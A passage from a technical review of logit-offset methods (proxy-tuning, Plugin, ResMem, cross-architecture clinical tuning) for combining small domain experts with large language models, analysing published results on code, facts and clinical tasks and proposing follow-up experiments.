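Training adjusts only the small model so that this product predicts the domain text. Where the large model is already right, the small model has little to learn, so it learns a correction to the large model.

Hiranandani and colleagues arrive at the product by treating the large model's token probabilities as a distorted version of the domain's. A full correction would need a probability for turning each token into every other token, which is about 10 billion numbers for a vocabulary of 100,000. They instead use one multiplier per token, which the small model computes from the text so far.

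Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding logits, so Plugin resembles an offset without the subtraction. Dou and colleagues tried a similar sum in 2019 with a separately trained language model and gained nothing on average. Plugin doesn't need the subtraction because its small model was trained with the large model's predictions already in the sum. Like an offset, the product doesn't guarantee any token a minimum probability.

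The researchers tested Plugin on restaurant descriptions, sentences built from listed facts, sentences built from everyday words, and Adidas product descriptions. The table shows BLEU scores with Llama-3.1-8B as the large model.

| Method | Restaurants | Listed facts | Everyday words | Adidas products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 32.3 | 14.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| With three examples in the prompt | 35.3 | 20.3 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
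| Small model alone | 24.5 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Weighted average of the two | 35.2 | 19.2 | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Plugin | 36.9 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 6.1 |

Plugin scored highest on all four, though its lead on the Adidas descriptions is within the variation between runs. Human judges compared 100 of those descriptions with ones from three-example prompting and preferred Plugin's in 81% of cases. Plugin didn't always score highest with weaker large models. When the large model was a medium-sized GPT-2, the small model alone scored higher than Plugin on restaurant descriptions, with a BLEU of 23.8 against 18.6.

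These results count against simple averaging, but the small model in the average was a single-layer network trained from scratch on little data. Such a network would make a poor independent source, unlike an expert that starts from a pretrained model. The prompts also mostly supplied the content, so the tasks mainly tested phrasing. On the Adidas data, the share of typical brand words that appeared rose from 13.8% to 25.6%, which is a change of style. Hiranandani and colleagues warn that reweighting may not be enough for complex reasoning.

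Han and colleagues applied the same idea to facts. They add the logits of a small model, ResMem, to those of Mistral-7B, and train ResMem so that the sum matches what Mistral-7B predicts when its prompt includes relevant Wikipedia passages. ResMem therefore learns the difference the passages make, and Mistral-7B can then work without them. On the 38,627 questions, adding ResMem corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 right answers wrong, a net gain of 0.84 percentage points. A version of *MLP Memory*, trained to imitate the nearest-neighbour search and combined with Mistral-7B by averaging, corrected 633 and made 482 wrong.

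Part of the reason is that the search puts too much probability on single tokens. It gave one token at least 95% of the probability at 87% of positions, while Mistral-7B did so at 22%. A small model that copies such targets becomes confident enough to override right answers. This small model answered fewer questions correctly than ResMem, even though it had a lower perplexity on a separate sample of Wikipedia (7.44 against 8.66). This is direct evidence that perplexity is a poor guide to factual knowledge.

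Han and colleagues then gave both kinds of small model the same targets, from Mistral-7B with passages, so that only the training and the way of combining differed. Overall accuracy was nearly the same. The model trained on the sum of logits kept 96.1% of the large model's right answers and corrected 1.5% of its wrong ones. The model trained alone and averaged in kept 94.1% and corrected 2.3%. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since averaging replaces more of the large model's answers, both right and wrong. An organisation that mainly wants to add new facts might accept losing more right answers, although none of these experiments compared averaging with an ordinary offset or used facts that the large model could not have seen.

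A small model trained with its scores added to a large model's also depends on that large model. When Han and colleagues used their small model's scores alone, its answers were almost worthless. Their small model also takes Mistral-7B's internal state as input, so a hospital that changed its large model would have to train a new small one. By contrast, each of Cao and colleagues' memories worked with all 11 Qwen models unchanged.

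## Whether a larger model adds anything to a small code specialist

An organisation that trains a small model thoroughly enough may no longer need the large one. The best published test of this comes from programming. Developers have trained small code specialists on hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than a hospital group could collect, and automatic tests can check whether the programs these models write work.

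### The code experiment

Liu and colleagues used CodeLlama-7B-Python as the expert, Llama-2 7B as the small base model, and the pretrained Llama-2 13B and 70B as the large models. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta made the expert by training Llama-2 7B on 500 billion tokens, mostly code, and then on another 100 billion, mostly Python. Based on the proportions in the paper, about 510 billion of these tokens were code. Llama 2's pretraining included only 80 billion tokens of code, so the expert had trained on about seven times as much code as the large models, counting repeated tokens.

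CodexEval, better known as HumanEval, has 164 problems, each giving the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do. DS-1000 has 1,000 data-science problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and Liu and colleagues used 200 of them. They sampled 20 programs per problem at a temperature of 0.8 and calculated pass@10. The directly tuned models in the table are the larger versions of CodeLlama-Python.

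| Test | Large model | Large model alone | Expert alone | With offset | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval | 13 billion | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 |
| CodexEval | 70 billion | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 | 13 billion | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 |
| DS-1000 | 70 billion | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

The offset improved both large models on both tests, but the combination beat the expert in only one of the four rows, by 1.8 points. Each score has a sampling error of up to about 3.6 points, so chance could explain three of the four differences from the expert. It probably can't explain the fourth, on DS-1000, where the 13-billion-weight combination scored 10.8 points below the expert.

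The combinations were also slower than a directly tuned model. When Liu and colleagues ran the three models one after another, generation took about 2.4 times as long at 13 billion weights and about 1.5 times as long at 70 billion. A programmer who had this expert would have gained little or nothing by adding either large model.

### The gap closed at different sizes

On CodexEval, the offset closed 71% of the gap to direct tuning at 13 billion weights, but only 32% at 70 billion. On trivia, the share rose with model size. The table compares six of Liu and colleagues' tests and shows what share of the gap the combination would have closed if it had only matched the expert's own score.

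| Test | 13 billion: gap closed | 13 billion: if equal to expert | 70 billion: gap closed | 70 billion: if equal to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 95% | 94% | 97% | 91% |
| Trivia | 84% | 84% | 98% | 59% |
| Arithmetic, expert trained on the task | 84% | 77% | 76% | 53% |
| Arithmetic, chat expert | 77% | 64% | 53% | 32% |
| CodexEval | 71% | 78% | 32% | 25% |
| DS-1000 | 54% | 89% | 28% | 41% |

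On four of the six tests, the method closes less of the gap as the large model grows, so the decline is not specific to code. It can happen because the expert stays the same while the large model improves. If the large model alone already performs nearly as well as the expert, matching the expert closes little of the gap.

The large model adds much less to the expert on code than on the other tests. At 70 billion weights, the combination closed 39 percentage points more of the gap on trivia than the expert alone would have, and more than 20 points more on both arithmetic tests. On the code tests, it closed 7 points more on CodexEval and 13 points less on DS-1000.

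The contrast with trivia suggests that a large model adds more when it already has the relevant knowledge. The large models already had most of the trivia answers, but they had been trained on much less code than the code expert, so they had less to contribute. On this reading, the offset supplied coding knowledge that the large models lacked, since it almost doubled the 13-billion-weight model's score on CodexEval. But if the large model and the small base model make similar predictions about code, the sum nearly reproduces the expert's predictions. In that case, the improvement shows only that the expert can program.

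The large models did have some of the skill, however. Rozière and colleagues report that with 100 attempts per problem, the untuned 70-billion-weight Llama-2 solved 87.0% of HumanEval and the 13-billion-weight model solved 61.2%. By the standard used for facts, the larger model therefore contained solutions to most of these problems. A few of its successes may have been lucky guesses that passed weak tests. Even so, missing knowledge alone can't explain why the combination barely beat the expert on CodexEval. Missing knowledge may explain more of the result on DS-1000, where many solutions depend on the exact names of library functions.

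### Does general pretraining stop helping?

The correction in the regrouped formula is the large model's logits minus the small base model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that it doesn't help because general pretraining at a larger scale is of no use to a model already tuned to a domain.

Model size still matters when the larger model is trained on code. With the same amount of code training, Rozière and colleagues' Python models scored 70.3% pass@10 on HumanEval at 7 billion weights, 77.4% at 13 billion and 82.8% at 34 billion. Their 70-billion-weight model scored 89.3%, but it had trained on a trillion tokens in the first stage instead of 500 billion. The extra training makes direct tuning at 70 billion weights look somewhat better than it would in a fair comparison, and so makes the offset's share of the gap look smaller.

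General pretraining also helps a code model that trains on code afterwards. Rozière and colleagues trained two identical 7-billion-weight models on the same code, one starting from Llama 2 and the other from random weights. By the end of training, the model that started from random weights predicted code only as well as the other had 240 billion tokens earlier. Some of that advantage may come from the code in Llama 2's pretraining. But the result suggests a narrower version of Liu and colleagues' explanation, in which general pretraining helps with code mainly by preparing a model to learn from it. An offset can't provide this benefit, because the large model never trains on the code.

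Even the narrower version doesn't explain the losses. A useless correction would leave the expert's score about the same, but the combination with the 13-billion-weight model scored 10.8 points lower than the expert on DS-1000. Replacing that model with the 70-billion-weight one raised the combination's score by 5.0 points on CodexEval and 7.8 on DS-1000. So larger-scale pretraining probably contributes something, while another effect of combining the models lowers the score.

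### Noise in the correction

The subtraction could be responsible. If the expert has learned the exact name of a function's argument but the large model and the small base model have not, the difference between those two models' logits is mostly noise. The formula adds that noise to a prediction that was already right.

Programs are especially sensitive to such errors because one wrong token can make the whole program fail. If the correction spoils 0.5% of the tokens that the expert would have got right, a four-token trivia answer remains intact 98% of the time, but a 100-token program only 61%. Ten attempts make up for this on easy problems. But on a problem that the expert solves in one attempt out of ten, the same error rate lowers the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 65% to 46%.

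The expert's separate training may contribute to the problem, because it doesn't account for the logits that the formula later adds. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) describes Consistent Proxy Tuning, a variant that trains the small model through the combined output. The paper reports better results than with ordinary proxy-tuning, but notes that the training requires frequent queries to the large model. This supports the idea that the mismatch between training and use hurts performance, although it doesn't show how much of the loss on code the mismatch explains.

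### Ten attempts at each problem

The scores also depend on how varied the ten programs are. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@10 of 50%, and so does a model that solves each problem in 6.7% of attempts. If the combination makes the sampled programs more alike, it could lower pass@10 while improving the typical program.

Which model scores higher can depend on how many attempts each gets. In Rozière and colleagues' tests of their instruction-tuned models on HumanEval, the 13-billion-parameter model beat the 34-billion-parameter one by 42.7% to 41.5% with one greedy attempt each. With ten sampled attempts (pass@10), the larger model won by 77.2% to 71.6%. Liu and colleagues report only pass@10 for code, so we don't know whether their combinations would have beaten the expert on a single attempt.

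There is some evidence that an offset need not reduce the variety of answers. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) added an offset from a model with 1.5 billion weights to one with 32 billion, and tested the combination on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The combination did better with four attempts per problem than the large model alone with sixteen. Its lead grew with more attempts, which would be unlikely if the offset had made all the answers similar. But these were mathematics problems, and a code specialist that has learned fixed ways of using a library might behave differently.

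### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have repeated the code-specialist experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Zhang and colleagues came closest. They combined Qwen2.5-32B with a small Qwen expert that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length, checking and revising its work. They then measured the average success rate of single attempts on 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

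The expert solved 36.2%, the large model 48.3% and the combination 54.1%. The larger model therefore added almost 18 points to the expert, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. But this large model was already better at programming than the expert, which mainly contributed a way of working through problems. A 32-billion-weight model that had learned directly from DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.4%, so the offset closed only 21% of the gap between the large model and that one.

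Zhang and colleagues also trained the small model to correct the large model's mistakes, using pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. This improved the combination's average score in mathematics but lowered its code score to 52.4%. This kind of correction may therefore need training examples from the domain where people will use it.

In *Enhancing Domain-Specific Code Completion via Collaborative Inference* (2025), Yu, Gao and colleagues studied a more lightly trained specialist. They trained a 1.3-billion-weight DeepSeek-Coder model on code from particular programming frameworks and compared it with an untuned 6.7-billion-weight version. The models had to complete lines of code exactly as the original programmers wrote them.

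| Result (% of lines) | Django | Flask | Spring | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model correct | 45.90 | 45.95 | 48.44 | 54.85 |
| Small specialist correct | 40.66 | 43.57 | 42.40 | 48.32 |
| Only the large model correct | 12.13 | 9.76 | 9.90 | 10.26 |
| Only the small specialist correct | 6.89 | 7.38 | 3.86 | 3.73 |

On 10% to 12% of all lines, the large model's completion was right and the specialist's was wrong. An example from a Java project shows how the two can complement each other. The large model called a function that clears a cache instead of one that stores something in it. The specialist chose the right function but gave it the wrong arguments. When the researchers supplied the function's name, the large model filled in the arguments correctly.

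Yu and colleagues used a classifier to choose between the models' predicted tokens, without subtracting a small base model. Exact matches improved over the large model by an average of 9.13% for code from the same project and 5.57% for code from the same framework. A large model can therefore add something to a code specialist, at least when the large model has also trained heavily on code and the specialist has learned only a narrow area.

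Today's general models are also much better at programming than Llama 2 was. In *AdaptEval* (2026), a test of adapting existing code to a new purpose, the best general models beat code specialists in every setting. For common programming languages, a large general model is now unlikely to be weaker than the small specialist paired with it. Specialists are more promising for private libraries and in-house languages, but recent work on these tends to use the small model alone. *Small, Fast, and Certain* describes a one-billion-weight model trained on about a billion tokens of a company's own variety of SystemVerilog, a language for designing chips. *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026) tests ways of adapting small models to two Python libraries, without combining them with a larger model.

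### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could check the effect of sampling variety without generating new programs, because the 20 programs per problem that Liu and colleagues sampled are enough to estimate the success rate of a single attempt (pass@1). If the combination beats the expert on pass@1, it has a benefit that pass@10 did not show.

To test whether the correction adds too much noise, researchers could multiply it by a number between 0 and 1 before adding it to the expert's logits. At 0 the result is the expert alone, and at 1 it is ordinary proxy-tuning. If a value such as 0.2 beats the expert alone but 1 does not, the large model has useful information but the full correction adds too much noise. If no value beats the expert, Liu and colleagues' explanation becomes more likely.

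Another experiment could replace Llama-2 13B with Code Llama 13B, which was trained on more code, and the small base model with Code Llama 7B, while keeping the same Python expert. On HumanEval, Code Llama 13B has a pass@10 of 69.4%, the expert 70.3% and the directly tuned 13-billion-weight Python model 77.4%. A combined score near 77% would suggest that Llama-2 13B had been trained on too little code, while a score near 70% would suggest that the problem is the method of combining the models. The models don't match perfectly, because the two Code Llama models were also trained to fill gaps in the middle of programs and the Python expert was not.

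HumanEval requires little knowledge of specialised libraries, so a test of missing knowledge needs different problems. Researchers could train a small model on a library released after the large model's training data ended, and sample repeatedly from the large model to confirm that it can't produce the library's function names. They could then compare the small specialist, the large model with the specialist's offset, and a directly tuned large model on programs that need those names. If the large model with the offset wrote more working programs than the specialist, the large model would have contributed general programming skill while the offset supplied the names.

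## Whether the offset changes facts or ways of writing

Researchers can record how much an offset changes each token's probability as the large model writes. An offset that mostly changes style should affect words such as "However" and "I cannot", while one that adds facts should also affect names, numbers and doses.

### Words that a chat expert moves

Liu and colleagues added the offset from the 7-billion-weight chat model to Llama-2 13B and measured how much it changed the probability of each token the combined model chose. In arithmetic word problems, they compared the two sides of each intermediate equation. To write the left side, such as "16 − 3", a model must choose the correct calculation, while the right side has only one correct value. The offset raised the chosen token's probability by an average of 0.131 on the left side and 0.056 on the right.

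They conclude that the offset contributes more to setting up reasoning steps than to stating facts. But the offset has less room to raise probabilities on the right side of an equation. Once the text reads "16 − 3 =", a 13-billion-parameter model probably gives "13" a high probability already, and a token that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 percentage points. The small shift may mean only that the large model could already do the arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about how the offset affects answers the large model doesn't know.

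The list of the ten tokens whose probability rose the most on TruthfulQA includes "Here", "Additionally", "While", "common" (mostly in "is a common myth") and "personal" (mostly in "I don't have personal"). Such words open an answer, challenge the question or decline to answer it. However, the list covers only tokens that appeared at least 100 times in the model's answers. Few names, dates or places could appear that often across 817 questions on varied subjects, so the list might have looked much the same even if the offset had changed many facts.

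In one of their examples, the offset does change a factual answer. When a question asks who really caused the attacks of 11 September 2001, the large model alone leans towards "Bush", and the offset moves it towards the first token of "extremists" or "terrorists". The large model's training data surely contained the right answer many times, so the offset brought out knowledge the model already had.

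Another reason for caution about lists of shifted words is that connecting words have many substitutes, so they may shift a lot whatever the new information is. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measured how token probabilities change when a prompt includes a positive or a negative version of privileged information. Under both versions, connecting words such as "But", "So" and "Wait" dominated the largest shifts, and the two lists of the 50 largest falls had 47 tokens in common.

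The choice of expert matters even more. Chat training teaches a model few new facts, so all three views imply that a chat expert's offset will mostly change style. A clinical expert has trained on text full of medical terms, so its offset may also raise the logits of those terms.

Higher scores for medical terms would not show that the large model had gained medical facts. In *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of six clinical specialties and measured the log-probability of clinical terms in test questions. Training on any one specialty raised the log-probability of terms from the other specialties by similar amounts. The researchers attribute this to a general shift towards clinical language. An offset that raises the logits of a right drug and a wrong one equally makes the large model more likely to name a drug, but doesn't help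 it choose between the two.

These studies measure how much the offset shifts each word's score separately. To tell whether the offset adds facts, researchers would need to compare the offset for a correct name with the offset for a plausible wrong name at the same position.

### Pairing an old clinical expert with a new large model

Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, tested an offset from a clinical model. They wanted a hospital to be able to train a clinical model once and reuse it with each new general model. Their large model was Qwen3-30B, from 2025. The small base model was Llama-2 13B, and the expert was MeLLaMA-13B-chat, whose developers had continued pretraining Llama-2 13B on 129 billion tokens and then tuned it to follow instructions on clinical notes and tasks.

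Qwen3 and Llama-2 split text into different tokens, so the researchers had to map one vocabulary to the other. Their method, Cross-Architecture Proxy Tuning, chooses each token as follows:

1. Qwen3-30B proposes its 20 most likely next tokens.
2. The program turns each candidate into text, splits that text with Llama-2's tokenizer and keeps the first piece that isn't a space.
3. It subtracts the small base model's log-probability for that piece from the expert's.
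4. It adds the difference to Qwen3-30B's log-probability for the candidate and picks the candidate with the highest total.

If $i$ is a candidate and $f(i)$ is its first piece in Llama-2's vocabulary, the score is

$$s(i) = \log p_{\text{large}}(i) + \alpha\,\big[\log p_{\text{expert}}(f(i)) - \log p_{\text{small base}}(f(i))\big]$$

with $\alpha = 1$. In a plan for monitoring a patient after surgery on a forearm graft, for example, this changed Qwen3-30B's choice from "cardiac" to "perf", the beginning of "perfusion" (blood flow).

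The mapping loses some of what the expert has learned. If two candidates begin with the same piece in Llama-2's vocabulary, they receive the same offset, even when the expert gives one of the full words a much higher probability. Hayase and colleagues avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that continue the text with the same byte, so that all three models make predictions over the same set of bytes. This makes generation slower, because the program writes one byte at a time.

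A word outside the top 20 can't appear, even if the expert gives it a high probability. When Ronaghi and colleagues reduced the number of candidates from 20 to 5, the score on one validation task fell only from 89.9% to 89.4%, and the score on another barely changed. So on these tasks the offset seems to have mostly reordered words that already had high probabilities under Qwen3-30B.

### Results on six clinical tasks

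In the three classification tasks, the model decided whether a statement follows from a clinical note, picked the specialty of a medical transcript from a list of 40, and labeled the follow-up instructions in sentences from discharge summaries. The researchers measured accuracy and macro-F1, a score that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. In the other three tasks, the model wrote treatment plans after operations, conclusions for radiology reports and summaries of hospital stays. A jury of language models rated these texts out of 5, and another model judged what percentage were free of risk.

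| Task | Measure | Qwen3-30B alone | Expert alone | With offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from notes | Macro-F1 | 85.8 | 53.9 | 88.6 |
| | Accuracy | 85.0 | 53.5 | 88.5 |
| Specialty | Macro-F1 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| | Accuracy | 35.0 | 21.0 | 32.0 |
| Follow-up labels | Macro-F1 | 24.0 | 19.2 | 22.4 |
| | Accuracy | 54.0 | 78.5 | 58.0 |
| Treatment plans | Jury score | 3.825 | 1.989 | 3.882 |
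| | Risk-free | 63.33 | 45.83 | 70.83 |
| Radiology conclusions | Jury score | 4.394 | 3.379 | 4.414 |
| | Risk-free | 65.00 | 35.00 | 56.67 |
| Hospital summaries | Jury score | 3.932 | 2.906 | 3.973 |
| | Risk-free | 30.00 | 14.14 | 31.00 |

Adding the offset to Qwen3-30B improved its results on 8 of the 12 measures. Ronaghi and colleagues emphasise their method's average advantage of 41.4% over ordinary proxy-tuning. But ordinary proxy-tuning requires the small and large models to share a vocabulary, so they ran it with an older large model, Llama-2 70B chat, from 2023. Most of the advantage therefore comes from using a better large model. By a simple average of the 12 ratios, which is evidently not how they calculated their figure, Qwen3-30B is 56% ahead of the proxy-tuned Llama-2 whether or not the clinical offset is added to Qwen3-30B.

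Compared with Qwen3-30B alone, which is the fair baseline, the offset often changed scores only slightly. On a simple average of the 12 measures, the change was 0.1%. The classification tasks had 200 examples each, so the score changes amount to seven more correct answers on inference from notes, eight more on follow-up labels, and six fewer on specialty. The paper reports 100 texts each for treatment plans and radiology conclusions, but the risk-free percentages fit 120. If there were 120, the offset produced nine more risk-free treatment plans and ten fewer risk-free radiology conclusions. For hospital summaries, the difference was one text in 100.

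The validation results suggest how much scores can vary for other reasons. The researchers tested the number of candidates and the offset strength separately. Both tests appear to include the final settings, but the macro-F1 on inference from notes was 89.9% in one and 86.2% in the other. That difference is larger than the offset's gain on the task.

The expert was much more accurate than Qwen3-30B only on the follow-up labels, where it led by 24.5 points. The offset raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy there by only 4 points. The expert's low macro-F1 suggests that it often chose a common label, so even this gain may come more from favoring such labels than from distinguishing the sentences by meaning.

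The study's results are more encouraging when the offset is compared with averaging. UniTE, which averages the probabilities of Qwen3-30B and the expert, scored lower than the offset on all 12 measures and beat Qwen3-30B alone on only three. The expert is much weaker than Qwen3-30B at most of these tasks, and averaging brings in its weaknesses along with its clinical training. The offset's subtraction cancels many of the weaknesses that the expert shares with Llama-2 13B. This is evidence against averaging in an old specialist's probabilities at equal weight, but not against giving them a small weight.

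### Which clinical words moved

To see what the offset contributed, Ronaghi and colleagues sorted 280 frequent tokens from the treatment plans into categories by hand. For each category they averaged the difference between the expert's log-probability and the small base model's.

| Average offset | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Decisions and actions | Monitor, Perform, Confirm |
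| Positive | Assessment | findings, indicated |
| Positive | Reporting verbs | underwent, reported |
| Positive | Hedging | likely, possible |
| Positive | State of a condition | acute, severe |
| Near zero | Diagnoses | pneumonia, carcinoma |
| Near zero | Medical roots | throm, neph |
| Near zero | Reproductive and gynaecological terms | uterus, fetal |
| Negative | Formatting | brackets, asterisks |
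| Negative | Word endings | opathy, otomy |
| Negative | Age and time modifiers | -year, -old |

They conclude that the offset mainly changes how Qwen3-30B expresses its medical knowledge, making the text read more like a clinical note. This agrees with Mitchell and colleagues' view and with the small average gain in the Apollo exam test.

However, the near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers chose tokens only from the most frequent quarter, so a drug name that appeared in one plan would be left out. The diagnosis category has only four tokens: "pneumonia", "carcinoma", "fever" and "hemorrh". Llama-2 13B must have learned these words thoroughly before its clinical training. That left little for the expert to change in their scores, so new drug names would be a better test.

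An average can also hide large changes that cancel out. If the offset raises the score of "infection" by 2 where that word is right and lowers it by 2 where it is wrong, the average change is zero, although the offset has improved every choice. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives an example of the problem from models trained by reinforcement learning. "The" is among the most common tokens at positions where training changed a model's predictions a lot, but at most positions where "the" appears, the predictions hardly changed. The treatment-plan averages also cover only tokens that the combined model wrote, so when the offset removes a wrong term, the fall in that term's score doesn't count.

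The offset changed some facts in the plans as well as their style. Two physicians examined five plans in which the researchers had marked the offset's effect on each word. In the plan for the forearm graft, the offset changed a monitoring period from 24–72 hours to 24–48 hours, which the physicians considered closer to normal practice. In a plan for a patient recovering from a caesarean section, Qwen3-30B would have written that early walking reduces the risk of infection. The offset changed "infection" to the correct term, "thromboembolism" (a blockage caused by a blood clot).

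Qwen3-30B probably already contained both facts, since the first token of each replacement had to be among its 20 most likely. The marked words can also exaggerate the offset's contribution. They show only what Qwen3-30B would have written next, and it might have mentioned the missing point a few words later on its own. The offset left serious errors in place. A plan for a patient with a mechanical heart valve included unusual targets for blood clotting and blood sugar, and suggested an epidural, which the physicians considered generally unsafe for someone on blood thinners.

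### Clinical text or instruction tuning

The expert differed from the small base model because its developers had trained it both on clinical text and to follow instructions. Either kind of training could make words such as "Monitor" and "Confirm" more likely in a treatment plan, so we can't attribute the whole offset to training on clinical text.

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, give some evidence of how much instruction tuning can matter in a medical model. They removed the weight changes that fine-tuning had made to three medical models, then retested the models on medical classification and multiple-choice questions.

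| Medical model | Its starting point | Average accuracy | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloe-Alpha | Llama-3 8B, pretrained only | 72.4% | 25.3% |
| Aloe-Beta | Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained only | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| MediPhi | Phi-3.5, already instruction-tuned | 79.3% | 78.9% |

Removing the changes hardly affected MediPhi, whose starting model could already follow instructions, but Aloe-Alpha lost almost two-thirds of its score. On MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, Aloe-Alpha fell to 10.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Much of the improvement in its test scores from fine-tuning therefore came from learning to give valid answers. Aloe-Beta's smaller loss shows that this share varies between models.

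Ronaghi and colleagues limited this problem in their classification tasks by forcing every answer into a fixed format with a valid label. The gain on inference from notes therefore can't come from better formatting, although the expert may have learned how annotators use the labels. Instruction tuning could have had more effect in the writing tasks, where the offset did best. A cleaner experiment would use the expert as it was before instruction tuning, so that the offset contained only the effect of clinical text.

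### How much the last layer can reproduce

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of chat training is a matter of restyling. They define superficial knowledge as what a model can gain by changing how it selects tokens, without changing how it processes the text before them. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, its final internal state, and multiplies this by a matrix $W$ to obtain its logits. The researchers left everything up to $h$ unchanged and trained only a correction to the matrix:

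$$\text{logits} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

$\Delta W$ was chosen to bring the pretrained model's token probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's. This removed all the toxic and harmful responses detected in Llama-2, as full chat training did. The table gives results for arithmetic word problems and for TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

| Model | Arithmetic: pretrained | Arithmetic: new last layer | Arithmetic: chat | TruthfulQA: pretrained | TruthfulQA: new last layer | TruthfulQA: chat |
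|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 33% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 40% | 65% | 74% |

For the two Llama-2 models together, the new last layer recovered 58% of the gain in arithmetic and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA. It recovered only about a quarter of the arithmetic gain for Mistral. The unrecovered part seems to involve more than style. In one problem about the price of pastries, Llama-2 with the new last layer set out every step correctly but added \$204, \$160 and \$330 and got \$894. The chat model used much the same layout and got the right total, \$694.

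The researchers also made a version that predicts the chat model's changes from the pretrained model's top logits, so that they could train it on Llama-2 7B and apply it to Llama-2 13B. This version raised the 13B model's arithmetic score from 6.6% to 16.8%. Liu and colleagues raised it from 6.6% to 26.4% with a full offset from the 7B chat model. If the two setups are comparable, simple restyling accounts for about half of the full offset's gain.

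A "superficial" change can still involve facts, however. The last layer takes the model's internal state as input, and Gekhman and colleagues found that this state often contains a right answer that the model doesn't give. A new last layer could therefore bring out facts that the state already contains, but not ones it lacks, such as which new drug treats a particular condition.

Chen and colleagues studied only chat training, but the same method could test a clinical expert. Researchers could train just the last layer of Llama-2 13B to imitate MeLLaMA and use the resulting model as the expert in the offset. If Qwen3-30B gained as much from this expert as from MeLLaMA, its gains would not depend on new medical knowledge in the expert's other layers.

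### Adding the same correction at every word

Cohen and colleagues use a stricter control that applies the same list of corrections to every question, so any gain from it must come from general habits of writing and answering.

They built the list from the model's own attempts at training problems. If $p$ is the probability that the model gave token $y$ where it wrote it, the estimate for $y$ is

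$$\hat{Z}(y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{the token is } y \text{ and the final answer is correct}]}{p}$$

where the sum runs over $N$ positions drawn at random from the attempts. Dividing by $p$ stops common tokens from scoring highly just because they are common. The correction for $y$ is the logarithm of this estimate plus a small constant, shifted so that the corrections average zero over the vocabulary.

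With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. This is the most reliable of the three results because the test had 5,000 problems. Accuracy on simpler arithmetic problems rose from 33.9% to 34.8%, well within the margin of error. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the gain was three more correct answers. The researchers shuffled the GPQA options so that consistently choosing one letter would not help.

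The list raised the logit of the end-of-text marker and lowered the logits of words such as "Question", "Lesson" and "Explanation" and first names such as "Alice" and "Brian". Cohen and colleagues interpret this as discouraging the model from starting a new exercise, a lesson or an invented story. They state that the list can't supply the reasoning for a particular problem.

A rise of 2 or 3 points on a benchmark is therefore not enough to show that an offset has transferred knowledge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the score on recent news rose by 2.3 points, but a fixed correction is a less likely explanation there. They re-scored only the four answer letters, so a fixed correction could have helped only by correcting a general bias towards some letters. A fixed correction more plausibly explains the clinical gain on inference from notes, where always favouring one of the three labels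 could correct a bias in Qwen3-30B.

Researchers could test whether the clinical offset changes facts or ways of writing by averaging it over many notes and adding the same average at every step. If the average worked as well as the full offset, the expert would have contributed mainly vocabulary and labelling habits. If the full offset did better, the extra gain would depend on context, but it could still come from using clinical phrases in the right places. Separating that from medical knowledge would require questions whose right and wrong answers are equally natural in a clinical note, such as two doses of the same drug.

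## How much weight the small model should have at each word

Ordinary proxy-tuning applies the offset at the same strength to every token. The expert therefore has as much influence over a fact the large model predicts more accurately as over a dosage the expert has just learned. This may explain some of the disappointing results so far, such as the English exam questions on which a medical offset lowered the large model's score. If so, a better choice of strength could bring out knowledge that the offset already contains. However, no strength will help if training did not change how the small model scores the right answer relative to the wrong ones.

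### Moving the large model as far as the small one

Fan and colleagues choose a new strength at every token. They assume that tuning would change the large model's probabilities by the same amount as it changed the small model's, and they measure that amount by KL divergence. Let $P$ be the large model's probabilities, $\tilde{P}_\alpha$ the combined model's at strength $\alpha$, $Q$ the small base model's and $Q_{\text{ft}}$ the expert's. The program picks the $\alpha$ that minimises

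$$\big[\text{KL}(\tilde{P}_\alpha \| P) - \text{KL}(Q_{\text{ft}} \| Q)\big]^2 + \big[\text{KL}(P \| \tilde{P}_\alpha) - \text{KL}(Q \| Q_{\text{ft}})\big]^2$$

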